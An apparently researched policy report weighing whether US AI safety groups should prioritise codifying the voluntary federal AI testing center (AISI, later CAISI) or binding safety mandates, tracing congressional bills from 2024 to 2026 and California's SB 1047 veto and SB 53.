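# Should AI safety advocates push to codify a voluntary AI institute or press for binding mandates?

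## What were advocates choosing between?

Since 2023, groups in the United States that worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have asked lawmakers for two main things. One is a permanent legal basis for the federal office that tests AI models with their developers' consent. The other is a law requiring developers to test their models and meet safety rules. Most of the groups want both, but they are small, Congress passes few laws, and a lawmaker who has just voted for one AI bill may not want to consider another. So advocates have had to decide which request to put first and how hard to press it.

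Both requests concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them, their cost, or their developer's revenue.

### The institute

The federal office began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it on 1 November 2023, the same week President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). AISI's job was to support the department's work under that order. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test new systems.

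Commerce put AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency dating to 1901 with about 3,400 employees by late 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). NIST writes standards and has no regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or fine one that refuses. AISI could therefore test models only with their developers' agreement. NIST's lack of regulatory power was also part of its appeal. Laurie Locascio, then its director, told Bloomberg Government that NIST had worked with companies for decades and had "a pretty seamless relationship" with them. Senators of both parties spoke well of the agency.

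The institute was vulnerable because it rested on an executive order, which a later president could revoke, and Donald Trump had promised to do so. His administration kept the institute, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its brief and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI stays in NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for backdoors and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

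Lutnick presented all this as a break with the past, but advocates saw continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie had a point about the substance of the testing. But one Commerce Secretary had created the office and another had rewritten its mission, both by announcement and without a vote in Congress.

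### What codifying changes

Codifying an office (or authorizing it, in congressional language) means writing it into statute, so that only Congress can abolish it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the main House sponsor of codifying CAISI, argued for it at a hearing in early 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said that it is unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and that the work needs a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should codify CAISI.

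A statute would also define CAISI's purpose, which matters because people who agree on codifying it want different things from it. Obernolte stressed model evaluation, while Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, long a strength of NIST. Unless the statute lists model evaluation among CAISI's duties, a later secretary could quietly drop it.

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that Congress funds agencies in two steps. First, an authorization defines what an agency may do, either permanently or until an expiry date, but provides no funding. An appropriation then lets the agency spend money. If the authorization names a sum, House and Senate rules treat it as a ceiling on later appropriations. Congress can also appropriate money for something it has never authorized, though its rules discourage this,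 and under House rules an executive order does not on its own count as an authorization.

CAISI shows that authorization and funding are separate decisions. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, although it had never formally authorized the office, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's codification bill, which would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would let later Congresses appropriate up to that amount each year, but it would not provide any money itself or require them to. Obernolte called the figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew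 it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needs.

Codification would place no new obligations on companies. The Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have CAISI develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. A developer could still decline to let the government test its model.

Observers disagree about how free developers are in practice to refuse government testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may show their most capable models to the government before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects those assessments to build on CAISI's existing evaluations. An analysis in Just Security notes that the order creates no licensing requirement, and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The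 administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as de facto licensing. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot easily judge what a company would lose by refusing. Pressure of this kind comes from the White House and can end under a new president, and a statute that only made CAISI permanent would not turn it into a legal duty.

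### What a mandate adds

A mandate is a legal duty on AI developers, backed by penalties or by a power to block a model. Three federal proposals under consideration in December 2026, none of them law, show how much mandates vary in strength. Unless another source is named, the details here come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The lightest kind of duty is to test and report. In July 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under a law that required only this, a developer could still release a dangerous model as long as it had described the danger accurately. Trahan's later revision would let the government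 block dangerous models, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

A stricter law sets a standard that models must meet. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government-written safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by setting up a licensing regime that requires approval before any advanced model is released.

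Mandates can take a long time to come into force. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Mandates also need people to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that a proposed testing requirement that depends on CAISI would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before the requirement had real force.

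The requests for a voluntary institute and for binding mandates overlap more than the usual framing suggests. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could order companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. If Congress made CAISI permanent as a voluntary tester, the same office could later enforce a mandate.

Binding mandates have met far more and broader opposition than codifying a voluntary institute. Groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied in 2024 to make AISI permanent, and Axios records resistance only from a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas. By contrast, binding rules faced opposition from both parties. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's AI safety bill in September 2024 as too expansive and a burden on AI companies. J.D. Vance, before becoming vice president, told a Senate hearing that over-regulation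 would help only established technology firms.

| | Codify the institute | Pass a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes on a legal duty | The government, which must keep the office and its mission | Developers of frontier models |
| What happens if a company refuses | Nothing in law; CAISI goes without the test | Depending on the bill, a penalty, liability for harm, or a block on release |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, if Congress appropriates the money | Developers for compliance; taxpayers for the regulator |
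| Who has opposed it | A few Senate Republicans | Many companies and their lobbyists, and some leaders of both parties |

### The groups

Five organisations recur in this report. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group that works on a broad range of AI policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Encode began as a youth movement called Encode Justice. The Future of Life Institute, the oldest of the five, became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, was a small group that lobbied Congress for binding safety requirements.

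These five groups have mostly disagreed about order and emphasis, and they don't divide neatly into a codification camp and a mandate camp. In the summer of 2024, all five wanted Congress to authorize AISI. In September 2026, all but the Center for AI Policy signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which called for any federal law to include, at minimum, binding safety standards set by government. The signatories also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

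### The terms of the dispute

Sequencing means choosing which policy to seek first when one may affect the chances of the next. It matters because advocates have limited political capital, meaning the goodwill, credibility, staff time, money and legislative time they can use to press a demand.

A weaker measure can be a stepping stone, which raises the chance of a stronger one later, or a substitute, which lowers it. People in industry take the first possibility seriously too. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) told its readers that the old fear of a voluntary system later becoming mandatory remained.

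Lock-in occurs when a weak rule persists because law or politics makes it hard to strengthen. One cause is preemption, in which a federal provision bars or overrides state laws on the same matter. The power to preempt comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and an executive order cannot exercise it alone, as the law firm MBHB's *The Viability of Trump's AI Executive Order* explains. Supporters of preemption therefore need Congress or a federal agency acting under a statute, and they have sought it in the same bills that would codify CAISI. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock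 (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its preemption.

People with short timelines think AI able to cause catastrophe will probably exist within a few years. They will give less weight to any plan whose benefits arrive late, whether it is a mandate that takes years to pass or a voluntary office that takes years to grow into something stronger.

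Advocates who want to start by codifying the institute point out that it already exists and has support in both parties, but that one official could close it or change its purpose. A modest statute seems achievable, and it would protect the testers whom any later mandate would need. If advocates campaigned for something bigger and failed, they might lose the goodwill of the lawmakers and companies whose support makes codification possible.

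Advocates who put mandates first argue that an office that tests only willing companies will miss the ones that most need testing. In the words of the September 2026 letter, voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". These advocates also fear that once Congress passes a bill with AI and security in its title, it will consider the matter closed for years. They think lawmakers' attention is scarce and should be used to seek a binding law.

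## What did the campaign to codify the institute achieve?

Congressional committees approved bills to codify the institute in 2024 and 2026, but by mid-September 2026 neither the full House nor the full Senate had voted on any of them. The institute continued to operate anyway, so its record is a fair test of the campaign's central argument that an office that depended on one president's order might not survive the next president.

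### The letters of 2024

On 29 July 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led a joint letter asking the Senate Commerce and House Science committees to authorize AISI. More than 45 organisations signed, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, several universities, the National Retail Federation and all five of the safety groups described above. That summer, some of those safety groups were fighting some of the companies that signed over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

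The signers argued mainly that AISI would help businesses adopt AI. Many businesses saw the promise of AI, they wrote, but held back because of the risks of using it. They cited a survey in which 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. They argued that voluntary standards from AISI would reassure such firms, especially those outside the technology industry that cannot build their own tests. NIST had done something similar with its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to handling personal data that companies had used to win customers' trust. The signers also warned that without AISI the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries" already working on AI standards, a line that reappeared the same day in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Finally, the signers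 presented NIST's lack of regulatory authority as a strength.

The letter does not contain the word "catastrophe" or mention weapons or loss of control. It presents safety as a route to adoption, quoting AISI's own line that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Groups that exist because AI might kill large numbers of people signed an argument that would hold equally well if AI were merely unreliable. The wording did them little harm in the short run, since it didn't rule out binding rules later. But by signing, they praised the institute for lacking powers that most of them wanted some public body to have.

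The letter reached the senators two days before the Commerce Committee was due to take up the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, which would formally authorize AISI within NIST. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, led by Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The House Science Committee had its own version, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, whose title did not include the word "safety".

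Both bills had cleared their committees by 22 October 2024, when the same two organisers sent Congress a second letter, this time with more than 60 signers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called codification an easy step and "the single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass before the end of the year. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, spoke of giving the institute's work "certainty". Carson's ranking was easier to defend than it would have been in August, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent attempt at a binding law, less than a month before the letter.

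### Why the 2024 bills died

The sponsors' best remaining chance was the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that Republicans were the most optimistic people involved. One plan was to attach the institute to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The effort was urgent because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

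The plan failed because a few Senate Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the Commerce Committee. Cruz told Axios that he saw the bill and others like it as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. He had already tried to stop it in committee with an amendment to replace its text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order, the administration's AI Bill of Rights or anything similar. No other senator supported the amendment. But a proposal can be attached to a must-pass bill only if that bill's negotiators accept it, and an incoming chairman's objection matters much more in those negotiations than one vote does in committee. The alternative was a separate vote on the Senate floor, where a determined opponent can cause days of delay, and leaders seldom give that much time to a small bill.

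Congress was willing to write some AI testing into law that month. The defense bill set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the National Security Agency (Axios, 2024) but left out several civilian technology bills that members had hoped to attach.

Young replied that he would bring the bill back the following year and was "happy to call it something else". He also said that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to it. He was right about the text, since the bill left the institute's work voluntary. Cruz objected to where the institute came from and where it might lead. Advocates who support codification as a stepping stone to mandates can't easily dismiss the second concern.

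Cruz was not solely responsible for the failure. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. Bills on AI auditing and on a national research computing resource also stalled. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how Congress treats voluntary measures in particular. It does show that support from both parties, large companies and safety groups was not enough to pass a bill that placed no binding duties on companies.

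### The second attempt

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026* (frameworkbysettra, 2026) recorded that it went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. The newsletter suggested that federal standards might get through Congress more easily without preemption. By June, though, the draft Great American AI Act had incorporated text from the bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so federal standards and preemption were now part of the same proposal.

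The new version, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952, 2026), gives CAISI the mission of helping companies and federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Under its list of seventeen functions, CAISI would assess systems using public information or information that companies choose to provide, support red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and examine safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also keep a list of occupations that deserve priority in training and study ways to use AI against fraud. An office with a budget of a few million dollars could spend all its time on the harmless functions and still comply with the law. Under another clause, the director of NIST gets no new enforcement authority from the bill.

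Endorsements came from much the same coalition as before. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a set of statements released by Senator Todd Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart. Carson praised the bill for strengthening American leadership and did not mention danger. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, at least saw codification as a first step, asking Congress to pass the bill and then "follow it up" with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families.

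The other 2026 bill got further. Obernolte's measure, H.R. 9363, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and it concentrates more on frontier models than the Senate bill does. The section that would create the center still carries the heading "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability", the title of the House bill that died in 2024. The center, renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, would have to:

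- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- evaluate frontier systems made in the United States and in adversary countries;
- define within 180 days which systems count as frontier systems, and keep the definition up to date;
- publish its standards and guidelines, after consulting AI developers.

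A less conspicuous clause would exempt information that a developer gives the center from disclosure under freedom-of-information law, and would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. This protection makes companies more willing to hand over an unreleased model. It also matters to anyone who hopes to build a mandate on this office, because if CAISI's voluntary tests turned up something alarming, a regulator could not act on the information the developer had supplied unless Congress changed the clause or the regulator obtained the facts another way.

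Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the House Science Committee advanced it unanimously a week later, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee passed nine other AI bills alongside it.

The bill won unanimous support partly because its supporters postponed the argument about resources. Its $20 million a year is twice the $10 million appropriated for 2026. Obernolte withdrew both his $100 million amendment and another to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, favoured more money but wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", meaning that a larger sum might lose votes later. If he was right, even a voluntary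 institute becomes contentious once it has enough money to keep up with the industry it tests.

After that the bill stalled. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Meanwhile, the senators who had fought over the 2024 bill were turning to larger ones. In September Cruz was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, according to Semafor's sources, as relayed in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI. Codification may still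 pass as part of a larger law, but as a separate bill it had become somewhat less of a priority for the senators who knew it best.

### What the institute did without a statute

AISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Late that year, it and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. By 20 February, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure, NIST's director had left, and staff faced possible layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). It was reasonable that month to expect the institute to close.

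Instead, in June 2025 the administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name and put national security at the centre of its work. In a slide deck from that month, NIST (2025) described the new CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. The companies that signed the 2024 letters had wanted much the same thing. That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

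The testing programme grew most in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump's AI action plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes supplied versions with the safety guardrails turned down so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies named.

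This is an impressive record for an office that Congress had never authorized. The companies could always refuse, and the largest of them mostly agreed. But the growth owed little to the codification campaign. Companies have a good reason to volunteer for testing when they expect it to become mandatory, and the May agreements came a day after reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had led the White House to consider a mandatory review of new models.

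The center's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director. While Burns was still completing the paperwork, the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in only on 30 June, became the center's acting director, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

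CAISI also stopped publishing its research. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributed this to administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who told CAISI to stop while the government implemented Trump's June order. The Standing is a minor outlet, and its article credits CAISI with more than 40 published evaluations, which appears to be the number completed, so its account of who gave the instruction needs corroboration. The halt itself is better documented. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

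CAISI's exact role in the pre-release reviews under the June order is hard to establish. Its agreements already covered pre-release tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. But when the White House announced the unpublished framework for the reviews on 3 August, it did not disclose the tests or when companies would begin using them, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. By November the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had gained more control over it. CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

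### What a statute would have protected

Taken literally, the prediction that an unlegislated office would disappear was wrong. Trump revoked the order behind AISI and his officials kept the institute.

One reason is that NIST had support in both parties. In December 2024 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Bloomberg Government that housing the work at NIST might be among the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government. Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at George Mason University, had written the month before that the AI safety movement put many Republicans off because they saw it as a progressive cause. But he also said that the politics of a Republican administration would allow focused work on major AI risks, while those of a Democratic one would not. That forecast has proved more accurate than the fear that the institute would be abolished.

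The campaign may also have helped. Two letters had shown a business-minded administration that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft wanted the office to exist, for reasons unrelated to Biden. But no public evidence shows that the letters influenced Lutnick's decision, and companies with testing agreements could have made the same case privately.

Obernolte's 2026 bill, the most detailed guide to what Congress might have enacted, would have stopped only some of the changes to the office. This counts against the stronger version of the argument for codifying, which is that a statute would have kept the office doing the same work in the same way.

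| What happened | What Obernolte's bill would have changed |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Secretary rewrote the mission | Evaluating frontier systems would be a legal duty, which only Congress could remove |
| The department dropped one director before the job began, and the next left within months | The Secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment, but the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
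| The office stopped publishing its research | The center would have to publish its standards, but the director could keep any evaluation private |
| Staff began reporting informally to the White House | The center would stay in NIST, though its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council |
| The government kept its testing framework secret | The White House would have no new duty to publish it |

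A statute would have made the clearest difference to the institute's mission, but even there it could have backfired. A law passed in December 2024 would have locked in a Biden-era office just before a hostile administration arrived, and Trump's officials might have left it without staff if they could not reshape it. They may have kept the institute partly because they were free to rename it and refocus it on national security.

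The bill would have done more to strengthen the center's capacity and keep Congress informed about it. It would have let the Secretary pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the Vice President earns, which matters because the center competes with frontier laboratories for those people. It would also have required the Secretary to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals, measures of success, and staffing gaps. None of this would have guaranteed funding, but the annual report would have given a committee an early occasion to ask why the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing.

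The bill also falls short of the original request to make the office permanent. The office's authority would end five years after enactment, even though the bill authorizes money through fiscal 2032. Neither chamber had yet passed the bill. If Congress had passed it in the summer of 2026, the center would lose its statutory basis in the summer of 2031 unless both chambers voted to renew it.

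## What did the campaigns for binding law achieve?

Advocates of binding law have achieved more in the states than in Congress. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, none of these laws forbids a company to release a model that carries an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

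### SB 1047 on paper

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

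The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would have been a crime for a person.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

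Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. It also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use. Further duties continued after release:

- an independent audit every year, starting in 2026;
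- an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would have let developers judge their own models instead of requiring a licence, and the attorney general could have sued a company that judged badly. Civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had imminently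 threatened public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general would mainly have had to ask a court to order the company to stop.

The bill also required developers to consider AISI's guidance when carrying out their duties, so California's mandate would have drawn on the work of a voluntary institute.

### What Wiener gave up

The bill was stricter when Wiener introduced it. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April in *SB 1047* (2024) would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new state body to oversee frontier models. Wiener removed the division and several other provisions in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

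The Division's main tasks went to an existing agency under a nine-member board. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties from developers before a violation caused harm or imminent danger. A false certificate of compliance would no longer be perjury. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against them. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of companies, while "reasonable care" has centuries of legal precedent behind it. That precedent likely made the law's meaning more certain.

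A few changes made the bill tougher. Companies would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the Division. The state's rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought that the perjury clause and unfamiliar legal language in the early drafts had helped attract criticism to the bill. They also noted that developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary tort law, so the final text mostly spelled out an existing duty. If they are right, the bill would have burdened companies less than opponents feared. It would still have changed a good deal, because tort law usually applies after someone has been hurt and does not require a developer to write a protocol, hire an auditor or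 be able to shut a model down.

### The campaign and the votes

Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed it. Their main argument, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), was that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would not build on open models that somebody else might have to shut down. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two prominent California Democrats in Congress, also opposed the bill. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements.

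Anthropic gave the bill measured support after Wiener accepted some of its suggested amendments. Elon Musk endorsed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

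The Senate had passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the final version 48–16 and the Senate agreed to it 30–9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Wiener's concessions over the summer had weakened the bill and won over Anthropic, but opposition in the Senate still grew.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something basic would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. Finally, he wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI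 systems and their capabilities were developing, and he mentioned AISI's work as an example of how to gather it.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He promised to work with the legislature on one.

Supporters of the bill didn't believe the first objection. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources on the losing side, argued that nobody had opposed SB 1047 for being too easy on small models. Opponents had asked for guarantees that it would leave small developers alone. The blog attributed the veto to wealthy donors and allies of the governor, such as the investor Ron Conway. The evidence for that is thin, but Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on the stated reason. The AI safety law he signed a year later kept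 the same computing threshold, reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and applied regardless of where a model was used. Newsom could reply that size matters less in a law that mainly requires disclosure. Even so, he seems to have accepted the later bill because it required different things of developers, since the focus on the largest ones had hardly changed.

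### What California passed instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047. Its final report, published in June 2025, found "growing evidence" for several severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It did not endorse any bill. A group co-led by one of SB 1047's best-known critics had therefore accepted much of the bill's account of the danger but proposed a milder remedy.

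Wiener's next bill, SB 53, grew in stages. The version the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 did not require safety plans or incident reports. The Assembly added both after the expert report appeared. Dean Ball had suggested something similar after the veto, urging the safety movement to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces and seek agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Trade associations were opposed again, but no AI developer was on the official list of opponents. The final votes were 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

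Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't set a standard for danger thresholds or safeguards. Each company chooses its own, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version of its framework and its reasons within 30 days.

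Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. The duties that SB 53 kept from SB 1047 are also narrower. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Its whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks.

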